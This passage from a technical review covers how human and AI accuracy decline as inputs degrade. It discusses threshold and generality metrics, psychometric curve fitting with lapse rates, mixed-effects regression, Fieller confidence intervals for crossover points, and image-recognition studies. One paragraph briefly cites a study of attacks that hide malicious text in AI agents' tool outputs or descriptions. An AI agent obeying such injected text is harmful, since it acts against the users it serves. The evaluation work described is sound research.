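However, a relative cut-off counts o4-mini as collapsed at 78% accuracy but not phi4-mini at 58%. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, has the same problem with a stricter limit. It counts a failure as severe when a model loses more than a tenth of its clean score, which is nine points for a model at 90% and four for a model at 40%. A user who needs 75% accuracy should set the threshold at 75% for every model. For unanswerable problems, Golsefid's levels are types of flaw, so a collapse "at level 3" identifies the type of flaw that made the model fail but doesn't measure how much stress the model can take.

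Stability measures how well a model performs under strong alterations, not how much its performance has declined. A model with 72% accuracy on every test has a stability of 0.72, even though its accuracy has not declined. A model that starts at 98% and falls to 80% on the most heavily altered problems will usually have a higher stability.

### Is a shallow slope always better?

None of these numbers distinguishes a steady decline from a sudden one. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) try to capture the difference in tests that crop away more and more of a scientific picture. Their index includes the share of accuracy lost from each step to the next, averaged over the steps. This average can score a steady decline as worse than a sudden one. A model that stays at 90% accuracy for two steps and then falls to 40% gets 18.5%, while one that declines from 90% through 69% and 52% to 40% gets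 23.7%. The largest loss in a single step would have identified the sudden collapse, since it is 56% for the first model and 25% for the second.

The usual assumption is that a sudden fall is the worse of the two. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, give a reason to prefer it. They plot success against the difficulty of the task, which may come from noise or distortion, and call the result an agent characteristic curve. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, they define:

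capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve, in units of difficulty. Spread measures how far the curve departs from a perfect step, meaning complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it. Three invented systems with the same capability show how it works:

| System | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
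|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Ramp | falls evenly from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Flat | 50% everywhere up to 10, then 0% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

The flat system is the hardest to use, because it fails half of the easiest tasks and nobody can tell which half. Yet it would score as ideal on every measure of decline, because its slope is zero between difficulties 0 and 10. The step system has the steepest possible curve, but anyone who knows a task's difficulty can tell whether the system will succeed. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares such a system to a pocket calculator. People consider a calculator general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers that are too long for it, but they would not say the same of one that could multiply only even numbers.

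*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes the related argument that an average cannot predict performance once the mix of difficulties changes, because different curves can have the same average. The paper recommends generality as a basis for evaluation. However, its formula for spread is different and has the awkward consequence that a system perfect up to difficulty 10 counts as less general than one perfect only up to 5.

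Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found little sign of a trade-off between generality and capability in most of their data, which covered people, animals and machines. In a test of continuing letter sequences, two simple programs had high capability but lower generality than most of the 48 human participants, because they solved some hard sequences of one type and failed easy ones of other types. In another test, machines were more general than people of similar capability. The programs in these tests are older and mostly specialised, so the results are weak evidence about current AI systems.

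Generality also depends on how difficulty is defined. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general under one definition and a support vector machine was the most general under another. The more general system also isn't necessarily the better choice. In the first section's invented example, the machine's spread is about 1.5 steps and the person's is about 3.3, if their curves continue unchanged. The machine is therefore more general, but its capability is 3.3 steps, compared with the person's 5.3.

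### Limits people can see and limits they can't

Engineers have good reason to prefer gradual decline, because handling fewer aircraft after a radar failure is far better than handling none. That example compares some performance with none in the same conditions. The step and the ramp, however, have equal capability, so the step's advantage at low difficulty exactly equals its disadvantage at high difficulty. Which is better depends largely on whether someone can recognise the limit before acting.

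*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied people who had to learn where an AI system fails. Workers in an online game decided whether to accept the system's judgement of objects on an assembly line. Accepting a correct judgement earned them 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost them 16, and overriding the system earned nothing. They scored higher when the system's errors followed one simple rule, such as failure on all red squares, than when there were two rules. Random exceptions to the rule also made the system's limits harder to learn. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers, so the results leave out many of those who never learned the rule.

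With these payments, accepting a judgement is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose that cases are spread evenly across difficulties from 0 to 10 and that the worker can see each case's difficulty. The worker accepts the step system's judgements up to difficulty 5 and earns an average of 2 cents per case. The ramp is reliable enough only up to difficulty 2, and a tenth of its judgements in that range are wrong, so the worker earns an average of 0.4 cents per case, a fifth of what the step system earns.

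If the worker can't see the difficulty and cases arrive in random order, the advantage disappears. Both systems are right half the time, so accepting every judgement loses 6 cents per case, whatever the slope.

Gradual decline is useful when conditions worsen over time and early errors give warning. Suppose there are ten cases a day, difficulty rises from 0 by one unit a day, and the worker stops using a system after a day with at least two errors. If errors come at the expected rate, the ramp makes one error on the second day and two on the third, so the worker stops using it after it has earned 60 cents. The step system works perfectly for five days and fails all ten cases on the sixth, which leaves 40 cents. If the results arrive a day late, the ramp still earns 40 cents, but the step system loses 120. If the worker sees each result immediately and stops at the first error, the step system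 earns 184 cents, more than the ramp can be expected to earn under any rule. The case for a shallow slope is therefore strongest where feedback is slow or a batch of failures would be very costly.

A gradual decline is a useful warning only if somebody notices the early errors. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Accuracy fell gradually as tasks became harder for people, but with few exceptions the models also made mistakes on the easiest tasks, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely rely on them. Newer models were less likely than early ones to decline to answer and more likely to give plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers often missed the errors on difficult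 questions, so the errors gave users little warning.

A steep decline can be just as hard to notice. The three stronger models in Golsefid's study spotted missing information in more than 90% of cases but almost never spotted an impossible premise. They usually returned an ordinary-looking number instead, so a user who also hadn't noticed that the premise was impossible would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

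## How are slopes and crossover points estimated, and how certain are they?

Evaluators estimate slopes and crossover points by fitting curves to counts of right and wrong answers. The estimates depend on the form of the curve, the number of people and test items, and chance.

### The four parts of the curve

Psychologists who study perception call a curve of this kind a psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, use a version with four parameters for performance that improves as a signal gets stronger. Turned round for performance that falls with severity s, it becomes:

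success rate at s = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(s)

F(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(s − t)))

The guessing rate γ is the success rate that remains when conditions are so bad that the performer gets no information from the input. According to *Fitting the psychometric function*, analysts usually set it to one divided by the number of answer options, which gives 0.25 for four options. The lapse rate λ is the failure rate that remains however good the conditions are. For example, a person may blink or press the wrong key, and a machine may return an answer in a format the scoring program can't read.

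F, the part that depends on severity, falls from 1 to 0 and equals one half at the threshold t. The slope b is in logits per step. The logistic form shown here is one of several commonly used S-shaped curves.

The logit of F is b(t − s), a straight line that starts at bt when severity s is zero. In the running example, where γ and λ are both zero, the machine has a slope of 1.2 and a threshold of 3.24 steps, so its line starts at 3.89. If the test had four answer options and the machine lapsed on 2% of items, its score at the threshold would be 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.5, or 61.5%, and wouldn't fall to 50% until about 3.8 steps. Readers therefore learn little from a published threshold unless they know whether it refers to the raw score or to F.

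### What one lapse does to a slope

Wichmann and Hill describe an imaginary observer who has almost finished six blocks of 50 trials, choosing between two answers each time. The observer has made no mistakes in the block with the strongest signal, and the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at its threshold. On the last trial, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, which lowers the score for that block from 100% to 98%. If the analyst fixes the lapse rate at zero, the fitted slope drops to 0.560. If the analyst lets the lapse rate vary, the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before the blink.

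One trial has so much influence because curves are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. A steep curve with no lapses predicts almost certain success on the easiest trials, so a single failure there is very improbable under that curve. Fitting can make the failure more probable only by flattening the whole curve.

To find out how much this matters in ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 data sets, with lapse rates from 0 to 5% and between 120 and 960 trials each. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made the estimated slopes up to 30% too shallow. More data made the estimates more misleading, because the error stayed the same size while the confidence intervals shrank around the wrong value. Letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6% largely removed the error, though 120 trials were too few for reliable estimates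 under some test designs.

Lapses can also create a false crossover. Suppose a copy of the machine in the running example fails an extra 5% of the time, at random and at every severity.

| Severity | Machine | Copy with 5% lapses | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| 3 | 57% | 54% | 75% |

The copy scores 95% of what the machine scores at every severity, so it never overtakes the machine. But its scores at severities 0 and 1 match the person's. A straight line in logits through those two scores falls by only 0.51 per step and would cross the machine's line at about 1.9 steps. An analyst with data from only those two severities couldn't tell whether a performer declines slowly or is careless.

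Letting the lapse rate vary works only if the data contain information about it. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, warns that the method fails when few or no trials are in conditions easy enough for performance to have levelled off. An evaluator who wants to measure a decline therefore also needs plenty of easy items.

### One regression for both performers

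The usual way to compare two slopes is to fit both curves at once. Let H be 1 for the person and 0 for the machine. The running example then becomes a single equation:

logit(success) = 3.892 − 1.305 × H − 1.20 × s + 0.70 × H × s

The second term is the person's deficit under clean conditions. The last term is the *interaction*, which lets the effect of severity depend on who performs the task. Without it, the equation would force the two lines to be parallel. If the test allows guessing or lapses, the analyst applies the equation to F instead of the raw success rate.

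*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses such a test to compare attacks on AI agents. The attackers hid malicious text in either a tool's output or its description. Letting the effect of the hiding place differ from model to model improved the fit by 1351.5, compared with the roughly 26 that chance alone would give. The two hiding places are not ordered by severity, so this interaction has no slope, but the calculation is the same.

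The equation also needs terms for the particular people and items in the test. Answers from the same person resemble each other, as do answers to the same item, so 800 answers from four people provide much less information about people in general than 800 answers from 800 people. A mixed-effects model accounts for this by giving each person and each item a *random effect*, which is its deviation from the average, and estimating how much these deviations vary.

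Ignoring differences between tasks can make the standard error much too small. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded 48% of the time. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Allowing for differences between tasks gives 7.3 points, nearly three times as much. The smaller figure would be about right if the agent had attempted 400 different tasks once each.

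Results can vary more between items than between models. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway the judgments of 12 language models, differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variance and differences between models for 2.6%. The remaining 91% or so was variation within each combination of model and item.

People may differ in how fast they decline as well as in where they start, so they need random slopes too. If individual slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits per step, the average slope of four people has a standard error of at least 0.15, however many questions each person answers. With 36 people it could fall to 0.05. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven language models across 54 languages, gives each model a random slope for the number of pieces its software splits a word into.

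The machine should have a random effect if the claim is about machines in general, and a fixed effect if it is only about the machines tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random, because evaluators want conclusions that also hold for items and wordings they didn't sample. It treats models as fixed, because evaluators usually choose particular ones on purpose. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three language models rated the writing of language learners. The reliability of their combined ratings is 0.93 if the three stand for language models in general, and 0.98 if the claim covers only those three. A buyer choosing between one product and the current staff can therefore treat the product as fixed, but a claim that machines in general decline faster than people needs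 a sample of both.

### When a difference in slopes is a matter of scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that a larger drop in recall does not necessarily mean faster forgetting, because the relation between recall and the quality of the stored memory may be curved. A standard inference in memory research is that if recall drops further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another, forgetting is faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible relations between recall and memory quality. The inference held under two of them, but under the third forgetting was equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth the order reversed.

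The same thing happens to degradation curves. Suppose one system falls from 98% to 94% when conditions worsen by one step, and another falls from 73% to 45%. The second loses seven times as many percentage points, but both lose about 1.2 logits. When two curves both decline without crossing, any difference in their slopes can disappear under some rescaling.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that psychologists had mostly missed this point. They examined 66 significant interactions from one year of a journal on ageing, a field that often asks whether difficult conditions hurt older people more. Only four were clear crossings, which no rescaling can remove. In most of the others, two of the scores seemed equal, so the lines touched without crossing. Rescaling can't remove such a pattern if the scores really are equal, but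 failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that they are. The researchers had to classify almost half of the 66 by looking at plots. Of 100 students and academics shown examples, only four recognised a removable interaction.

Converting scores to logits straightens some curves, but floors and ceilings can still make equal declines look different. The example of the machine's careless copy illustrated the effect of a ceiling. To see the effect of a floor, suppose two performers each lose 1.2 logits of F per step on a test with four answer options. Over one step, the stronger performer's score falls from 91% to 77%, and the weaker one's from 53% to 37%. In logits of the raw score, the stronger performer loses 1.13 and the weaker one 0.68, because lucky guesses raise the weaker performer's score more.

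It is useful to check whether a conclusion holds on another reasonable scale. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), which studies language models that play psychiatric patients, does this for interactions in scores on a 24-point scale. Refitting on a logit scale reduced the interactions' share of the variance from 1.31% to 1.02%, so most of the effect remained. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) calculates how far a survey's response scale would have to bend before a result changed. A slope difference is more trustworthy if only an extreme bend would make it disappear.

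For some decisions, the appropriate scale is clear. Public health officials, for example, may prefer plain probabilities, because differences between them translate directly into numbers of people at risk (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007). But such differences do not by themselves show that a scanner is inherently more fragile than a radiologist.

A crossover doesn't have this problem, because the higher of two scores stays higher under any rescaling that preserves order, as long as both curves are rescaled the same way. An analyst who corrects people's scores for lapses but not the machine's can move a crossover or create one.

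Three performers can show that declines really differ even if none of their curves cross. Loftus gives a set of numbers that works as an example:

| Performer | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Q | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| P | 55% | 35% | 10% |

If some rescaling made the three curves parallel, each rescaled score would be the sum of a number for the performer and a number for the severity. R scores higher under moderate conditions than Q does under mild ones, so R + moderate > Q + mild. Q scores higher under severe conditions than P does under moderate ones, so Q + severe > P + moderate. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives R + severe > P + mild. But R scores 50% under severe conditions and P scores 55% under mild ones, so no such rescaling exists. With real data, chance could produce a five-point gap, so the test needs precise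 scores.

### How wide is the interval around a crossover?

If each performer's line starts at an intercept a and loses b logits per step, setting the two lines equal gives the crossover:

s = (a_machine − a_person) / (b_machine − b_person) = 1.305 / 0.70 = 1.86

The crossover point is a ratio of two estimates, so it is unreliable when the denominator could be close to zero. A denominator of zero would mean that the lines are parallel and never meet. The threshold of a single curve is also a ratio, of its intercept to its slope. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), the model Gemma 3 12B judged which of two populations was larger. The fitted intercept was −0.231 and the slope was 0.737, which puts the midpoint at 0.313. This means the model chose one of the options half the time only when its population was about 24% larger than the other. With 100,000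 answers, such a ratio is fairly reliable.

*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains Fieller's method, the classic way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio. Suppose the intercept difference has a standard error of 0.25, the slope difference has a standard error of 0.20, and the two errors are independent. At any candidate crossover c, the machine's estimated lead is 1.305 − 0.70c, with a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.20²c²). If c is the true crossover, the true lead there is zero, so the 95% interval consists of every c at which the estimated lead is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

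| Candidate c | Machine's lead, logits | Standard error | Distance from zero, in standard errors | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 3.55 | no |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 1.89 | yes |
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.65 | 1.22 | yes |
| 5 | −2.20 | 1.03 | 2.13 | no |

Solving for the points where the distance is exactly 1.96 gives an interval from 0.98 to 4.46 steps, which extends much further above the estimate of 1.86 than below it. The more common delta method, which replaces the ratio with a linear approximation, gives a symmetrical interval from 0.61 to 3.12 and so misses much of the upper range.

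If the standard error of the slope difference were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the interval would have no upper limit. For very large c, the distance from zero approaches 0.70 / 0.40, or 1.75 standard errors, and never reaches 1.96. The data would then be consistent with any crossover beyond 0.76 steps and with any value below −15.4. Those negative values would mean that the lines meet on the far side of clean conditions and that the machine's lead grows as conditions worsen. Such data make a very early crossover unlikely but can't establish that a crossover exists at all.

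Franz cites a proof that any method guaranteed to give two finite limits can be wrong far more often than its stated 5%. Ordinary bootstrapping, which recalculates the ratio on many random resamples of the data, has this flaw. If analysts publish crossovers only when their intervals are finite, the published intervals can also miss the true value far more than 5% of the time.

The errors in the machine's starting lead and its rate of decline are usually not independent, although assuming so simplifies the arithmetic. If luck raises the machine's scores under clean conditions, both estimates are too large, and the two errors partly cancel in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the original standard errors give an interval from 1.39 to 3.13, about half as wide as the one that assumes independence. Readers can't calculate this narrower interval if a study publishes only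 the two standard errors.

With 54 independent answers from each performer at each of the five severities, the slope difference in the example would have a standard error of about 0.20. Raising that number to 200 would give an interval for the crossover of about 1.3 to 2.2 steps. These figures ignore differences between people and between items, so a real study would need more answers for the same precision.

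An analyst can also check for a reversal more simply, without fitting straight lines, by testing separately whether the machine is ahead at one tested severity and behind at another. With 54 answers per severity, the machine's five-point lead under clean conditions is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be luck. With 200 answers per severity, the lead is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, and the machine's deficit at severity 3 is nearly 4.

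### Averages of abrupt failures

The slope of an average curve may describe none of the tasks behind it. For example, a machine might handle each of ten tasks perfectly up to some severity and fail it completely beyond that. If the first task fails at a severity of half a step, the second at one and a half, and so on up to nine and a half, the average success rate falls by ten percentage points per step. The average curve then shows a steady, gentle decline, even though the machine fails each task abruptly.

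*EdgeBench* (2026) reports a similar effect in a benchmark where agents improve with experience. The curves for single tasks were often jagged and unlike one another, but their average came closer to a smooth S-shape as the number of tasks grew.

A machine that always gives the same answer to the same input gets a given blurred picture either right or wrong, so its success rate on that picture can only be 0 or 100%. Any gradual slope in its results must come from different pictures failing at different levels of blur. The machine's performance will therefore seem to decline more gradually on a benchmark with very varied pictures than on one with similar pictures.

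Averaging over people flattens curves too. Suppose one person starts at a logit of 4 and another at 0, and worse conditions lower both by 2 logits. Their success rates fall from 98% to 88% and from 50% to 12%. The average falls from 74% to 50%, a drop of only 1.05 logits rather than 2. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) derives the same discrepancy for medical treatments and shows that it arises even when the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

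Comparing one machine with the average of a group tends to make the human decline look more gradual than it is for a typical member of the group. A mixed-effects model estimates the slope for a typical individual, while a plain regression on pooled answers estimates the slope of the average. Predicting how many errors a whole workforce will make requires the average, while predicting how suddenly the inspector on duty will start to miss cracks requires the individual slope. The two kinds of human curve can also cross the machine's curve at different severities.

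### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once shows how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from differences between tasks rather than chance. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at some severity. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, two runs of a randomly chosen task will both succeed 50% of the time. If it has an independent 50% chance of success on every run of every task, both runs will succeed 25% of the time. The average score is the same in both cases, so repeated runs are needed to distinguish them.

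An analyst can estimate that agreement for a task with y successes in n runs as y(y − 1) / (n(n − 1)). Five successes in ten runs give 22%. Squaring the success rate instead gives 25%. That method overestimates agreement on average because it also pairs each successful run with itself.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to curves of success against task length, which have the same averaging problem. It cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the apparent randomness in an average score therefore comes from stable differences between tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't.

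Repeats can't replace new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty of an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / runs per task) / number of tasks

If success probabilities on 20 tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one run per task gives a standard error of 11.2 percentage points. Twenty runs per task reduce it to 6.8 points, and more runs on the same tasks cannot reduce it below 6.5. Running 40 tasks once each would give a standard error of 7.9 points with 40 runs instead of 400. Repeated runs are useful when an evaluator wants to know whether failures on a given task are predictable.

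To measure how performance on a single task declines, the evaluator has to run that task at several severities, rather than repeatedly at one. This is easy with machines when the task uses pictures or sound, because software can, for example, blur one picture to five levels. It is harder with people, who may recognise a blurred picture because they have already seen the clear one. Evaluators therefore usually show each person each picture only once and spread the severities across people, which makes the random effects for people and items essential.

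### What a study should report

A reader can judge a slope or a crossover only if the study reports how it was tested and fitted. Here is what the entries might look like for an invented study of blurred pictures with four answer options:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Severity levels | Five, from clean to severe, with the same 200 pictures at each |
| People | 40, each of whom saw every picture once, at one severity |
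| Answers per picture and severity | 8 from people, one from each of 8 people; 8 repeated runs from the machine |
| Fitted form | Logistic; guessing rate 0.25; lapse rate free between 0 and 0.06 for each performer |
| Random effects | Intercepts and slopes for people and pictures; machine fixed |
| Estimates | Both intercepts and both slopes, with standard errors and correlations |
| Crossover | Fieller interval, published even if it has no upper limit |

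The people and the machine each give 8,000 answers here, but there are only 40 people and 200 pictures, so a study should report those counts separately from the total.

A study should also show that its chosen curve fits the data. The usual measure is the deviance, which compares the fitted curve with one that passes through every data point. Wichmann and Hill found that the standard tables for judging deviance are unreliable for the small data sets common in perception research. They recommend simulating many data sets from the fitted curve and checking whether the observed deviance would be unusual among them. A straight line in logits fitted to a sudden collapse in performance should fail this check if the study tested enough severities around the drop. If the study also publishes the individual answers, other researchers can try a different curve or scale.

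## Who loses accuracy faster when images and sound get worse?

Early image-recognition networks lost accuracy much faster than people did as images got worse. Later ones hold up better than people under some kinds of damage and worse under others, and the strongest speech recognisers now outperform human listeners in moderate noise, at least in English. Few of the studies that gave people and machines the same degraded inputs fitted slopes or crossover points, so most of the evidence is averages and plotted curves.

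### Twelve ways to spoil a picture

In 2018, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues published one of the largest early comparisons, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They degraded pictures in twelve ways and collected 82,880 answers in a laboratory, with five or six people in nearly every experiment. Participants sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. They saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, because the networks process a picture in a single pass and a longer look would have let people do more.

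The three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, were trained on ordinary photographs and did about as well as people on pictures in greyscale or false colour. People did slightly better at low contrast and under two changes to the pictures' frequency content. Their lead was larger under noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and three distortions from the Eidolon toolbox.

The mistakes of people and networks also became less alike as the signal weakened. People kept using all 16 categories about equally often, while the networks increasingly gave the same few answers. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost everything a bottle. Accuracy alone would not reveal this, because a network that always answers "bottle" scores one in 16 on a test with equal numbers of each category, the same as random guessing. Newer networks replaced all three long ago, so their steep decline is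 not evidence of how current systems perform.

By 2021 the gap between models and people had narrowed a great deal. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

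Average accuracy on the altered pictures was 43% for AlexNet, 56% for ResNet-50, 71% for CLIP and 83% for Noisy Student. CLIP learned from pictures and text together, and Noisy Student learned from 300 million pictures. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Once the researchers allowed for it, vision transformers had no significant overall advantage over convolutional networks.

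These averages don't measure how fast accuracy falls. Geirhos and colleagues left out the easiest level of each graded distortion and every level at which people averaged less than 20% correct. Leaving out the hardest levels makes sense for comparing patterns of mistakes, since people's mistakes have no pattern when they are guessing. But an average over the remaining levels doesn't show whether a model declined slowly or just started higher, or who does better once people can no longer recognise anything.

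### Severity as lost information

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) set out to cover the whole range of image damage. They recruited 7,718 people online and used 14 kinds of damage: four types of noise, six types of blur, two colour changes, a brightness change and frost. Participants again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on damaged pictures and 50,000 on the originals.

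Software settings are a poor measure of severity here, because the same increase in brightness can make a dark picture clearer and wash out a bright one. Shen and colleagues instead used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the original picture survives in the damaged one:

severity = max(0, 1 − VIF)

A severity of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means nothing useful remains. The estimate comes from a statistical model of pictures and human vision, so it doesn't fix the human curve in advance, as the scale built from human accuracy does. It works only for damage to the pixels themselves, not for rotation.

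The researchers chose settings at random, sorted the resulting pictures into 40 bands of severity and fitted a smooth falling curve to the success rates. Their settings covered 87% of the range for Gaussian noise, compared with 44% for the five levels in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, which almost entirely missed severities below 0.5. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix had nearly the same average accuracy on those five levels, but one did better over the full range.

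Two indices compare each network's curve with the human one:

human-relative index = 1 − (area by which people lead / area under the human curve)

superiority index = area by which the machine leads / area under the machine's curve

The human-relative index is 1 if the machine at least equals people at every severity, and the superiority index is 0 if it never leads. For the invented machine and person of the first section, the indices are 0.89 and 0.03 between severities 0 and 4. Since the first is below 1 and the second is above 0, each performer leads at some severities, so the curves cross. The indices don't show where they cross or who leads at lower severities, which a user choosing between the two needs to know.

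None of the roughly 20 networks matched human accuracy over the full range. Under Gaussian noise, the three best were more accurate than people only at severities above 0.85, where there was almost nothing left to see. People led under mild and moderate noise, whereas in the invented example the machine leads while conditions are good. The networks' lead has little practical value unless a large share of real cases are that bad. Both indices give every severity equal weight, though Shen and colleagues suggest other weights for particular uses, such as giving heavy snow more weight for a system that will work in the Arctic.

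Human accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point, at a severity of about 0.8 for noise, and then quickly. The curve had almost the same shape for all four types of noise, and a second shape fitted five of the six blurs. The networks' performance depended more on the exact type of damage. Under heavy damage, most did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although people can hardly tell the two apart. So one human curve can cover several similar kinds of damage, but each network needs a separate test for each kind.

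The accuracy curves of two models can also cross. Under uniform noise, DeiT-B stayed closer to human accuracy than the smaller DeiT-S up to a severity of 0.8, then dropped steeply to far below DeiT-S. DeiT-B has the better human-relative index, but DeiT-S has the better superiority index.

A different test measured whether a picture gets the same label before and after it is degraded. Three networks matched or beat people on this test across the full range of Gaussian noise. The comparison probably favours the networks, because no participant saw the same picture twice. The human score must therefore come from comparing different people's answers, whereas each network's answers are compared with its own.

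The 2021 and 2024 studies both found that people do better than models with blur, but their results for uniform noise disagree. The best models of 2021 beat people on average, while no model in the 2024 study matched people across the full range of noise tested. The two studies covered different noise levels, and Shen and colleagues' 2024 study did not include Noisy Student, the most accurate model of 2021. The results don't settle how today's models compare with people, because the networks in the 2024 study date from 2023 or earlier and neither study tested a current multimodal model, one that handles both pictures and text in conversation.

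People sometimes lose accuracy faster than machines. In experiments with shrinking patches of a picture, the success rate at the critical size fell by 0.71 for people and by 0.14 for machines, according to *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020). When the patches were chosen by testing a machine instead of people, the drop for people was small.

### What training on damaged pictures changes

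How fast a network's accuracy falls depends heavily on which distortions it was trained on. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained copies of the network ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single kind of distortion. Each copy beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing under uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two kinds of noise look much the same to people.

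Training on many kinds of damage at once did not prepare two networks for a new kind. Both learned to handle eight kinds of pictures well, but each scored only 11% to 14% on the one type of noise missing from its training. Guessing would have scored 6%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored more than 70%.

If human and AI accuracy cross at some level of one kind of noise, that result may not hold for another kind, even if the two look alike to the people who chose the test. Publishing a test can also make it less informative, because developers can train their models on its distortions and slow the loss of accuracy there without slowing it under other distortions.

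A small amount of training can change how a model's accuracy declines as images get worse. Shen and colleagues retrained an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures, and its human-relative index rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur, from 0.64 to 0.83 for median blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost. The training pictures had the same kinds of damage as the test pictures, so these gains may not carry over to other kinds of damage.

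Training a network to resist one kind of image change can make it less accurate on others. The 2021 study included versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny and computed to fool a network. The most heavily trained version averaged 50.1% on the study's altered pictures, compared with 54.5% for the version without this training.

It is also unclear how much of the progress by 2021 came from better vision and how much from familiarity. The researchers thought it unlikely that CLIP had seen many of the exact distortions in their tests, but likely that its 400 million training pictures included plenty of greyscale and low-contrast ones. Either kind of progress helps users when the damage is common, but gains from familiarity may not carry over to new kinds of damage.

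### The information cost of fewer errors

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off*, reanalysed the human data from 2018 and 2021 alongside 18 vision models. They report that people make smoother trade-offs and that networks have steeper slopes. These slopes come from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much information is needed to keep errors below a given level, and are not the slopes of degradation curves.

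The calculation has four steps:

1. For each kind and level of damage, count how often each true category received each answer, and convert the counts to proportions.
2. Infer a cost for each possible mistake from these patterns. Common confusions get a low cost and rare ones a high cost.
3. Find the answering strategy that keeps the average cost of mistakes at a given level while using as little information as possible. Repeating this for many levels of cost traces a curve of information against error.
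4. Summarise the curve by two numbers. The slope, β, is its median steepness, and the curvature, κ, is the variance of its steepness.

The strategy in the third step has the form

probability of an answer, given the true category ∝ overall probability of that answer × e^(−λ × cost)

where a larger λ makes costly mistakes rarer. The information is the mutual information between true categories and answers, meaning how much an answer reveals about the category.

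When two categories are equally common and all mistakes count equally, an error rate of D requires at least 1 − H(D) bits per picture, where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Reducing errors from 20% to 10% raises this minimum by 0.25 bits, or 0.025 bits per percentage point. Reducing them from 10% to 5% raises it by another 0.18 bits, or 0.037 per point. The slope of the curve of bits against error rate gives the extra bits needed for each point of error removed, and the curvature reflects how much that number varies.

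The noise doesn't increase in this example. β measures how much more information it takes to reduce error, not how much accuracy is lost with each step of noise, so a steep β doesn't necessarily mean a steep degradation curve.

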